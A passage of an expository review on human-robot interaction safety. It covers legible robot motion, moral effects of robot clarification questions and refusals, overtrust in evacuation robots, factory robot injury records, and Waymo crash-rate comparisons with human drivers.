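| Random side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing, and it was worse in one respect, because the robot did even less of the avoiding. People in a corridor can already see where the robot is going, and the clearest way for it to signal its destination is to drive straight ahead, even when that means driving towards someone. One participant complained of feeling about to bump into the robot each time. The original idea of legibility still holds if "goal" means whatever the other person needs to know, which in a hallway is whether the robot will pass on the left or the right.

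Participants averaged 1.11 metres a second and the robot's top speed was 0.33, so 1.63 seconds corresponds to about 2.3 metres of approach and 0.28 seconds to about 0.4 metres. People also changed speed less abruptly with the three robots that signalled a side. These are plausible signs of lower risk, since someone who swerves at the last moment is more likely to stumble or spill what they are carrying. But Goyal and colleagues chose the measure of when an encounter was settled after seeing no significant differences among the five versions on their questionnaire item on legibility, which asked whether people could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go. The amount of unnecessary turning in people's paths did not differ significantly either.

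The last column deserves more attention than the ratings, because people did more than three quarters of the avoiding even with the best robot. Healthy adults can do this easily, but a resident with a walking frame can't step aside as quickly, and a toddler may not step aside at all. A robot that passes smoothly among students could still collide with a resident or a toddler.

### Walking while distracted

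A signal in the robot's motion helps only people who notice it. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention in the formula as a number that divides all the costs, which makes the goals harder to tell apart. If inattention halves the costs in the two-mug example, the observer's confidence falls from 75 to 63 per cent for the straight path, but only from 99 to 89 per cent for the curved one. An exaggerated path should therefore keep most of its value when people are only half paying attention.

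Goyal and colleagues tested this with 45 new participants, who listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. They met three of the robots: Social Momentum, the one that inferred the person's preferred side, and the one that signalled nothing. The distraction worked, since participants walked more slowly than those in the first study, at 0.96 metres a second, and reported about twice as much mental demand.

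Encounters were settled 2.35 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the robot that inferred the person's side and 0.81 seconds with the one that signalled nothing, the same order as before. The researchers had predicted that signalling would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of that.

Distracted people's ratings of the three robots showed no significant difference in competence, discomfort or anything else the questionnaire covered, although their movements differed. Perceived safety was therefore a poor proxy here even for other proxies of safety, such as how people moved. A company that relied on customer surveys would have concluded that the signalling made no difference to people on their phones, who are among those most likely to walk into a robot.

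### When the robot guesses wrong

The robot that picked its side at random also shows what happens when a robot signals clearly but has not read the person. People nearly always have a preferred side, so a random choice will often be wrong. Even so, encounters were settled about a second earlier than with no signal, and people moved more smoothly. A clear signal gives people time to adapt to a robot that has misjudged them. They did not like this robot much, and one said that it didn't adapt to their walking style, but dislike is a tolerable result of a wrong guess.

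The experiment gives less support to the idea that the robot needs to read intentions. Inferring the person's side improved ratings of competence and comfort compared with choosing one at random, but it made no significant difference to how smoothly people walked or how early they settled the encounter. Social Momentum did settle encounters earlier, but it also made the widest and earliest swerves, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reading the person's intentions.

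A much simpler robot that always signalled the customary passing side might do nearly as well. People passed on that side in 76 per cent of encounters when the robot signalled nothing and in 81 per cent when it signalled its destination, so the simpler robot would suit most people without predicting anything about them. It would also be easier to test, because its behaviour would not depend on a prediction. Goyal and colleagues recommend that future studies vary signalling and custom separately.

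Misreading a person's intentions is more dangerous when the robot is touching them or holding something for them. *A Study on the Effects of Cognitive Overloading and Distractions*, which concerns robots that help people dress, criticises earlier designs for assuming that the person either adapts correctly to the robot or keeps cooperating in the same way throughout. A person whose phone rings halfway through putting on a sleeve may stop moving. If the robot predicted that the arm would keep rising steadily, it would then pull the sleeve against a still arm. A handover could also go wrong if the robot infers from an outstretched hand that a person is ready for their tea when they are reaching for the sugar.

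In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while the robot infers the person's goal and helps to reach it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a robot that moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred. Twenty people tried it in a two-dimensional simulation. With ordinary assistance, they correctly identified the goal the robot had inferred in 54 per cent of trials. This rose to 96 per cent when the robot made the goal moderately clear and to 99 per cent when it made it very clear. Some participants found the strongest version too assertive and preferred the moderate one.

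If these results carry over to real robots, a father who sees the robot moving the mug towards his hand too early could pull back or say "wait". He would have time to react if the robot's movement showed its guess two seconds before it let go of the mug, but not if it did so only a fifth of a second before, however clear the movement was. Simulated trials are well suited to testing this because researchers can make the robot guess wrong on purpose, without risk of scalding anyone, and count how often people stop it.

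### Slow robots and short acquaintance

The hallway robot was limited to 0.33 metres a second, as its manufacturer recommends. This is less than a third of walking pace and gives a person time to correct almost any misunderstanding. If the robot moved at 1.5 metres a second, it and the person would have to settle which side to pass on when they were about 4.3 metres apart, instead of 2.3, to have the same 1.63 seconds before they met. That distance would have been most of the length of the laboratory corridor.

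Speed also changes how people feel. Haney, Ammons and Choi, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and Texas Tech University, had 56 people work with a robot arm in virtual reality. Their ratings of surprise and fear rose significantly as the arm moved faster. At the slowest speed, 60 degrees a second, both averaged only about 1.2 on a scale up to 6. Speed affected what people reported more than what they did. The smaller effect on behaviour may be reassuring, or it may mean that people in a headset know the arm can't hit them.

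The 45 volunteers in the hallway walked at 1.11 metres a second, slower than the 1.6 that the factory standards assume. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the assumed speed rises to 2.0 metres a second when the person is within half a metre. Engineers can't replace the standards' figures with the volunteers' speed, because the volunteers waited for a gong before setting off.

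The volunteers were also young, with an average age of 22, and fairly familiar with robots. The tea experiment had a more varied group, aged 18 to 61 and mostly without technical backgrounds, but it had only 18 participants. People in both experiments spent little time with the robot. Each participant in the first hallway study walked with it for less than seven minutes, which was too short to become bored or careless. The looking back that Dragan and colleagues saw might fade after a few hundred repetitions of the task, along with the protection it gives.

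The experiments are also too small to reveal rare contacts. A version of the hallway robot that touched nobody in its roughly 270 encounters in the first study could still make contact as often as once in 90 encounters.

### Displays on self-driving vehicles

A self-driving car has no driver to nod at a pedestrian or wave her across, so designers can give it a display, such as a strip of lights or a line of text on the front, that tells people whether it is going to stop. The hallway results suggest that the display should tell a pedestrian at the kerb whether the car will give way to her, not where it is going, which she doesn't need to know.

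Legible motion is part of the action it signals, whereas a display is separate from the vehicle's motion. A robot that swings left to show that it will pass on the left has already started to do so. A car can display a message that it is stopping and keep going, because of a software fault or because it gave way to someone else and the pedestrian thought the message was for her. A pedestrian who also watches the car's speed will notice, but one who has learned to rely on the display may not.

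Whether a display helps therefore depends on how much people stop checking. Suppose that once in 20,000 crossings without a display, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that isn't stopping, and that the display prevents half of these mistakes. Over a million crossings, it prevents 25. If the display wrongly shows that the car is stopping once in 10,000 crossings, that happens 100 times in the same million. The display then causes more mistakes than it prevents if over a quarter of the people who see a false message step out because of it.

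A display is most useful if it lights up before the car brakes, because the pedestrian can then set off sooner. But at that moment she can't confirm the message from the car's speed, and at 50 kilometres an hour the car covers 14 metres every second. A message that appears once the car is visibly slowing saves less time but is much easier to verify. Braking a little earlier and harder than necessary would be the equivalent of legible motion, and it would work for a pedestrian who can't read the display or doesn't know what the lights mean.

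An experiment that only measures how quickly people cross, or how much they like the display, will make the early message look better. To test safety, researchers need to show people many correct messages followed by a false one, which they can do safely in virtual reality. They should record whether people still look at the car before stepping out, how that changes over the correct trials, and how many people are in the road when the car fails to stop. The same people should also meet cars without a display, because people used to waiting for a message might misread a car that never gives one.

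## Experiments with people on explanation, refusal and trust

A car's display can mislead pedestrians with a false message, but a robot that talks can mislead people without stating anything false, because they also draw conclusions from its questions. If a visitor says "Give the baby the tea" and the robot replies "The blue mug or the green one?", it seems willing to give the baby tea. Researchers have tested how such replies affect people's judgement, whether people stop when a robot protests, and how readily they follow a robot that has already made mistakes.

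### Asking which forbidden act is meant

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) showed 58 people short online videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. In the first video, Pepper told a researcher that an experiment had been running all night on one of the laboratory's two computers. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether it would be permissible for Pepper to knock over a computer, and whether Pepper would believe it was permissible.

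In the second video, half the participants saw the researcher tell Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then answered the two questions again.

On both questions, the group that saw the knocking-over video shifted towards "permissible" by about one standard deviation more than the other group. This means that a randomly chosen person from the first group had a roughly three in four chance of having shifted further than a randomly chosen person from the second. Participants had started out firmly against the idea, rating their own view at about 2 out of 7 on average. Pepper's brief question therefore seems to have made the act more acceptable to people who were only watching.

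Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the researcher's request could also explain the shift, because only one group heard a person ask for a computer to be knocked over. Viewers may have concluded that the computer was already broken or no longer mattered. For a fairer test, Jackson and Williams next kept the request the same and changed only the robot's reply.

### Checking before asking

When the robotic architecture DIARC found that a phrase could refer to two things, it asked which one the speaker meant before checking either meaning against its norms. Jackson and Williams (2020) corrected this in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* by putting the check before the question. For each possible meaning, the robot now copies its model of the world and simulates carrying out the command in the copy. It looks for a sequence of actions that would work without any forbidden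 action or state, and if it finds none, it records why. Its reply depends on how many of the meanings have such a sequence.

They demonstrated this on a simulated robot that may not destroy anything and may not pick up a fragile vase.

| Command | Meanings that survive | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the notebook" (one is red, one green) | Two | Asks which one |
| "Get the vase" (one is plastic, one fragile) | One | Announces that it assumes the plastic vase, explains why it cannot get the other, and fetches it |
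| "Destroy the notebook" | None | Explains that it cannot destroy either, because destroying is forbidden |

To test the new replies, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people a video in which a man or woman alone in an office asks Pepper to steal "the cash box" as a bonus. With the old system, Pepper asks whether to steal the green or the red one, while with the new system it explains that it can steal neither because stealing is forbidden. Viewers of the new version rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate. They also rated the theft as less permissible, and thought the robot would judge it less permissible too.

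The evidence that the reply changed how viewers saw the robot is much stronger than the evidence that it changed their own morals. The data were nearly 13,000 times more likely if the reply affected the robot's apparent view of theft than if it did not, but only about 19 times more likely if it affected the viewers' own view. The new reply both drops the old one's question and states the rule, so it may have strengthened people's objection to stealing or only avoided weakening it. A third version in which Pepper just answered "No" would have helped to separate these effects.

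Participants in both experiments had no chance to knock anything over or steal anything. Jackson and Williams used videos because it would have been unethical to have participants ask a robot to do something they thought immoral. We do not yet know whether people who hear the wrong question go on to behave worse, which is the question that matters for injuries.

The new method also removes a human check. Suppose a father says "Give the baby the cup", and the robot can see a cup of hot tea and a cup of milk. Only the milk passes the norm check, so the robot says it assumes he means the milk and hands it over. This saves time if the robot has identified the cups correctly, but if it has mixed them up, the question asked under the old method would have made the father look at them. Jackson and Williams recognise that the robot can assume the wrong thing when its knowledge is incomplete, and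 suggest waiting for confirmation where a mistake would have serious consequences. By that standard, the robot should wait for the father to confirm, because one of the drinks is hot.

Very vague commands, such as "Take the thing to the place", are harder because they may have hundreds of meanings to simulate. The robot could mention two or three likely meanings if it has checked them first.

### The wording of a refusal

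A robot that refuses a request also has to choose how bluntly to refuse. Jackson and Williams cite research showing that people judge and blame robots much as they do other people, so a clumsy refusal may make people think worse of the robot. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) apply a theory of politeness in which refusing someone threatens their "face", their wish to have others approve of what they want. They argue that this threat should be proportionate to how seriously the request violates a norm. A robot that scolds a man for a trivial violation can become less likeable, even though he shares the norm it is defending.

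In Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), *What a Thing to Say!*, people expected a robot to adjust its politeness to the situation, but rated direct, formal refusals as more effective and more appropriate than indirect, informal ones. Human manners are therefore not always the best model for a robot's refusals. Directness also suits safety, because "I can't give hot tea to a baby" is harder to misunderstand than a joke or a hint.

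People's reactions to a robot's refusal can depend on factors unrelated to the hazard. In *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) found signs that people view a refusal more favourably when the robot is male rather than female, and when the person whose command is refused is a man rather than a woman. A company that used customer ratings to choose its robot's refusals could build these preferences into the robot.

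These findings concern how people perceive a refusal. For safety, it would be more useful to count how often people do the dangerous thing anyway after hearing one, because the refusal they like best may also be the one they most easily ignore.

### A robot that protests

In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz measured what people do. They asked students at Tufts University to order a small humanoid Nao robot to knock down towers of aluminium cans. Toppling one tower was enough, but the instructions said more was better. Before the task, the robot appeared to finish building the red tower, cheered, and told the student how proud it was.

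In the first experiment, the robot obeyed every order from half of the 20 students, but objected when the other half told it to topple the red tower. It first pointed out that it had just built the tower, then that it had worked hard on it. At the third order it said "Please, no!", knelt and made sobbing noises. At the fourth it walked slowly to the tower with its head down.

All ten students with the obedient robot had it knock down the red tower, but only six of the ten with the protesting robot did. Briggs and Scheutz report this difference as significant on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043). A two-sided test, which also allows for protest backfiring, gives *p* = 0.087, so the first experiment is suggestive at best. In later experiments the robot protested to 27 more students, and about half spared the tower, but these experiments had no obedient robot for comparison.

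The reason for the protest seemed to matter little. In the last experiment, the robot pleaded for a tower that another robot had built, and 7 of 14 students spared it, about the same share as when the robot pleaded for its own. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students who gave way and those who insisted did not differ in discomfort, but those who insisted found the robot more annoying.

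Half is a high rate for such a simple intervention, but the students lost nothing by sparing a tower of cans. A father who is late for work has more reason to continue despite a protest. The robot also obeyed the fourth order, which would be a bad design for a real hazard. Protest is more useful when the robot cannot control the outcome, for example when a visitor who has heard its refusal picks up the mug himself. Protest could also be used to push people towards harm, and Briggs and Scheutz warn that displays of distress may upset people or lead lonely people to become attached to a machine.

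### Following a robot that had gone wrong

People may obey a robot too readily in a fire. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire emergency for volunteers who did not know the study's purpose. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Each volunteer then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, while the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

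Each volunteer opened a door to find smoke and a lit robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in was marked with exit signs. In the main experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier.

The other 16 volunteers took part in small exploratory studies of different failures. In one, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since all 26 in the main experiment followed the robot, the five who did not must have been in the exploratory studies.

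All thirteen people in the error-prone robot's group followed it, but with a sample this small, as many as one person in five could still refuse to follow such a robot. Most of the volunteers were college students. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette and colleagues also considered that people may have realised they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it.

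Following the robot was not obviously foolish in the main experiment either. A robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting may still know more about where a fire is than someone who has just opened a door onto smoke. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because people could see no way out of it and could remember a way that worked. Most of those who faced this choice still did not go back the way they had come, but there were only a handful of them.

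Online simulations have given different results. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports one in which a robot offered to lead people to an exit on the right. Some participants had seen the robot make mistakes earlier, and some saw a crowd running to the left. The table shows how many followed the robot.

| | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
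|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | Under 12% |

When the robot only pointed people towards a second robot further on, at most 27 per cent followed in any condition. In *Red or blue door* (2024), 75 people searched rooms in a virtual maze with an autonomous drone. They took its advice so rarely that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis.

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests one explanation, that a feeling of real danger makes people hand over responsibility to the robot. If so, online studies underestimate overtrust. But volunteers in a real building may also trust the university not to let anyone get hurt, in which case the smoke experiment overestimates it. Wagner, who worked on both kinds of study, says attempts to confirm the simulations with physical experiments had mixed results. Overtrust can clearly happen, but nobody yet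 knows how common it would be in a real fire.

### Reliance and reliability

Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a machine and how reliable it is. Drivers who stop watching the road in partly automated cars show overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. People who rely too little on a machine that works lose its benefit.

The table compares four ways of using a hypothetical evacuation robot that gives 90 right directions and 10 wrong ones. In the last row, the robot has a light that signals uncertainty for eight of the wrong directions and, mistakenly, for ten of the right ones.

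| How people use the robot | Right directions followed | Wrong directions followed | Reliance compared with reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | Too high |
| Follow nine times in ten, at random | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | Equal on average |
| Follow half the time, at random | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 | Too low |
| Follow unless the light shows doubt | 80 of 90 | 2 of 10 | Matched to the case |

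When a robot is 90 per cent reliable, people who follow its directions nine times in ten go wrong almost as often as people who always follow them, even though their rate of following matches the robot's reliability. Telling people the overall reliability would therefore do little for their safety. They need a way to tell the robot's good directions from its bad ones when they have to choose.

In the smoke experiment, a mistake on the way to the meeting did not stop any of the volunteers from following the robot. According to Georgia Tech, people questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. A signal of uncertainty would probably have to appear during the emergency to have any effect. It would also have to be accurate, since a robot that is wrong but registers no uncertainty would keep its light off and lead people into the smoke.

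### Reasons that persuade whether or not they inform

A robot's explanations should help people judge when to rely on it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations do this or only persuade. A simulated robot led online participants to a meeting room along a figure-of-eight route around office cubicles, which most people in a pilot study rated as bad performance. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran left while the robot offered to lead the participant right.

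About 60 people saw each message. The group that saw none came from an earlier experiment in the same simulated building.

| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| … because I am a robot? | 25% |
| … because I am an emergency robot? | 32% |
| … because I know the closest exit? | 44% |

The last two messages made a statistically significant difference compared with no message. "Because I am a robot" gives no reason. Nayyar and colleagues based it on a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people still complied with requests that gave empty reasons. Its effect here is uncertain, since the rise from 12 to 25 per cent could reflect anything from no effect to an increase of about 27 percentage points.

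The robot's claim that it knew the closest exit was the most persuasive message and the more worrying one. This single sentence nearly quadrupled the share of people who followed the robot, even though they had just watched it get lost on the way to a meeting. Both exits were the same distance away, so following it did not give them a shorter route.

This experiment could not show whether explanations help people calibrate their trust, because the robot never pointed to a wrong exit. A better test would have the robot point to a blocked exit in some trials and give its usual reason. If explanations improve calibration, people should follow the robot more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. If they follow it more often in both cases, the explanations have only made the robot more convincing.

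More detail did not help either. In a second experiment with 116 people, the robot gave either the short reason about the closest exit or a long one describing its camera, its training and what it knew about the emergency. The long version persuaded 39 per cent and the short one 42 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The long one also delayed people by about 7.5 seconds, enough time to walk 12 metres at the pace factory standards assume. A robot should therefore do most of its explaining before an emergency.

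People can also defer to advice that has no value. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had participants identify enemies and civilians under uncertainty in a simulation, while a robot gave them random advice. According to UC Merced's account, *Study* (2024), about two thirds of people let the robot change their minds when it disagreed, even though the researchers had told them that its abilities were limited and its advice could be wrong.

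Random advice makes someone who is fairly good at a task much less accurate. If a person is right 70 per cent of the time and gives way in two thirds of disagreements, random advice on a two-way choice will contradict them half the time and lower their accuracy to about 57 per cent. A general warning that the robot makes mistakes evidently did not protect people from this, as the table of directions would suggest, because the warning applied equally to all advice.

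### What the averages measure

The best-known meta-analysis in this field is *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, which Peter Hancock and colleagues published in 2011. It combined the results of ten studies that correlated trust with features of the person, the robot or the surroundings, and eleven experiments that changed such features. The average correlation was 0.26, so a typical factor accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in trust. In the experiments, trust differed between conditions by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a person from the more favourable condition would trust the robot more than one from the less favourable condition about 69 times in 100.

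The robot's performance affected trust most, and there was little evidence that people's own characteristics made a difference. Trust ought to depend on performance, but this finding concerns performance in general, and trust that rises with a good record can still be far too high when the robot fails. In the evacuation experiment, the volunteers who had seen the robot fail still followed it.

Hancock and different colleagues updated the analysis in 2021, in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, and identified further factors that influence trust. Both analyses measured trust, not injuries, near misses or correct decisions to override a robot, so an intervention that led people to trust a dangerous robot would count as a positive effect. These averages can help a designer predict what will make people trust a robot more, but the designer still has to find out whether people should trust that robot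 more.

### Human-like manners

Baxter argues that robots should follow human habits so that people can predict them, and this applies to speech as well as movement. A robot that stops, turns its head towards a child and says "hot" uses signals that most adults understand without training. The students in Briggs and Scheutz's experiment readily fell back on social habits, and some tried to bargain with the robot by offering to help it rebuild the tower.

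A robot's authority can also save lives. Wagner points out that people often assume alarms are false. When the World Trade Center in New York was bombed in 1993, people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. He therefore wants evacuation robots to have the commanding presence of a police officer. Such people might stay where they were if a robot hesitated and listed its limitations.

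But a robot's behaviour can also suggest abilities that it may not have. Protesting and sobbing seem to have made the Nao look more perceptive. Students rated its comprehension at 7.9 out of 9, against 4.1 for the obedient Nao, although both worked from the same short list of commands. Nayyar and colleagues are similarly concerned that explanations may lead people to credit a robot with more ability than it has. A robot's physical presence may matter less. Holbrook and colleagues found no difference between a robot in the room and one on a screen, but both looked human-like, so the comparison does not show what effect a plainly mechanical adviser would have.

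On this evidence, human-like signals are worth having when they give people specific, accurate information that they need at that moment. Signals of general competence are harder to justify, because people keep responding to them after the robot has stopped being competent. The robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" kept its label after circling the wrong room, and a few people followed it even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. An evacuation robot that loses track of its position should lower its arms and switch off its lights. Wagner's first principle is stricter, stating that having no evacuation robot is better than having one that may add to the danger.

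The same applies to routine warnings. If a kitchen robot says "careful, it's hot" with every hot mug, a father will soon take silence to mean that the tea is cool enough for his daughter. When its temperature sensor fails, the robot therefore has to say so or stop handing out mugs.

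## Injury records, crash data and accident investigations

Direct evidence about injuries has to come from machines already working in factories, on roads and at public shows. Injury records and crash reports show how often people get hurt. Accident investigations trace a single injury back to its causes, sometimes as far as a design decision.

### Injuries beside factory robots

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 that injured operators during robot-related tasks. Of these, 355 happened in manufacturing and 14 in services and construction. The paper gives yearly totals of 27 to 49, but these may be unreliable because it dates the lowest to 2007, before the study period.

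The count does not account for how many hours people spent near the robots. The paper describes Korea's 30 to 40 accidents a year as more than twice the number in OECD countries, but Korea uses unusually many robots for its size, so it could have more accidents even if each of its robots were safer than average.

The paper offers the number of robots as a crude substitute for operating hours. Manufacturing uses 89 per cent of Korea's industrial robots and has 96 per cent of the accidents, so it has about three times as many accidents per robot as other sectors. Factory robots may be more dangerous, or they may run for more hours a day with more people around them.

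According to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, analyses by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, show that severe finger injuries, including amputations, are common in incidents with stationary robots, often because the robot pinches or pins someone. Employers must report every amputation to OSHA but not every minor injury, so amputations would appear common in these records even if they were a small share of all injuries.

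OSHA's technical manual cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, maintenance, testing or setup rather than during normal operation. An accident at Tesla's factory in Austin fits this pattern. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that a robot built to move aluminium parts pinned a software engineer while he was programming nearby machines. According to the official report, someone had forgotten to switch off one of the three robots on the line, and another worker had to press the emergency stop.

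Most of these machines repeat stored movements, so the records provide little evidence about robots that choose their own actions, but they do suggest where human-centred design could help. A robot that recognised the engineer's intention to work nearby would have been useful, but a lock that cut the power to all three robots whenever anyone entered would have been simpler and would not have needed to recognise anything.

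### No injuries in 10,000 hours

Companies often report that a new robot has worked for thousands of hours without hurting anyone. How reassuring this is depends on how many injuries they should have expected in that time.

Suppose injuries happen independently at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The chance of none in $N$ hours is $e^{-rN}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time satisfies

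$$e^{-rN} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. For 10,000 clean hours, it is 3 injuries per 10,000 hours, or one every 3,333 hours.

Ordinary factory work is much safer than that. Infobae gives the average injury rate in the car industry as about one worker in 30 each year. If each works 2,000 hours a year, that is one injury every 60,000 hours. A group of car workers would therefore have about an 85 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 hours without an injury. The pilot's results are consistent with both a robot that adds no danger and one that is 18 times as dangerous as a car worker's entire job.

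To rule out a rate above one injury in 60,000 hours, the company would need 180,000 hours without an injury. If one injury occurred, it would need about 285,000 hours. If an update changes how the robot moves near people, hours logged under the old software are only indirect evidence about the new version.

### Driverless cars and their human benchmark

Only driverless taxis have driven enough miles to support much stronger conclusions. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless cars in several American cities and voluntarily publishes their mileage. Its own researchers wrote the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025.

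Researchers estimated how often human drivers would have crashed over the distance Waymo's cars drove by combining police-reported crashes with estimates of total mileage in the cities where Waymo operates. They included only the types of vehicle and road that Waymo uses, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, they also corrected for the roughly 32 per cent that people never report to the police.

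The human crash rate used for comparison with driverless cars counted vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 vehicle miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A company records every crash involving its own cars, so it has to use the second figure for human drivers. If it used the first, a driverless car that crashed as often as human drivers would look twice as dangerous in this example.

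Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo's cars.

Waymo's website now extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82 per cent. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 per cent.

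A city's record of no serious-injury crashes can be misleading if the cars have driven too few miles there. The website shows 100 per cent fewer of these crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, Waymo drove 67.1 million miles without one, so the upper bound on its rate is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, it drove only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, above the human benchmark of 0.22. Waymo's cars could therefore have a higher rate of serious-injury crashes in Atlanta than human drivers do, and have avoided them so far by chance.

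### A second comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. The comparison used Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

Companies had to report far more trivial incidents than human drivers do, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The table shows how much the crash rates depend on this judgement. The last column compares each rate with the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

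| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported driverless crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| Those that people would report, or might | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| Only those that people would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row, which seems reasonable and is less favourable to Waymo than the last row. The first row is not a fair comparison, but its numbers are accurate, and a newspaper could use them to report that driverless cars crash more often than human drivers.

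Counting injury crashes requires less judgement. The overall reduction in these crashes is almost identical in the two comparisons, but the underlying rates differ widely.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's website | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Overall reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Human drivers in San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
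| Reduction in San Francisco | 90% | 76% |

The two San Francisco figures for human drivers differ by a factor of five. Waymo corrects its figure for unreported crashes and weights it towards the busy streets its taxis use, while the IIHS figure is uncorrected and covers a wider area that includes Oakland. Each comparison treats the cars and the human drivers in roughly the same way, but comparing Waymo's rate from the website with the human rate from the IIHS paper would wrongly suggest a reduction of only 55 per cent.

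### Empty cars, deaths and average drivers

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from driverless cars often having no one in them. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, another preprint, estimated the size of this effect for several companies that operate driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 44 per cent of crashes when the driverless car had people in it, 14 per cent when it was empty, and 66 per cent when a person was driving. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity.

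This benefits the public if the empty car replaces one with a driver in it, but less so if the taxi is driving around between fares and adding to traffic. A passenger deciding whether to get in also needs the figures for occupied cars, but nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate them.

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in 50 million miles of driverless operation. Human drivers in the same areas were in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would have been in about 1.1 over that distance. Driverless cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

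Deaths also do not always reflect the driverless car's behaviour. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after another car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Comparisons of crash involvement count such a case regardless of fault, as they do for human drivers. However, the comparison on Waymo's website leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, such as when a Waymo stops suddenly and the two cars behind it collide with each other.

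The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, because those drivers are on its roads, but it is a low standard for an engineer. If sober, attentive drivers would have avoided half the injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark, the reduction compared with them would be 64 per cent instead of 82.

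There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same kinds of road. Two groups using different methods reached similar results, and the difference is too large for the known biases to explain. This evidence does not extend to other companies, which do not publish enough mileage data to calculate an injury rate.

### Which part of the design made the difference

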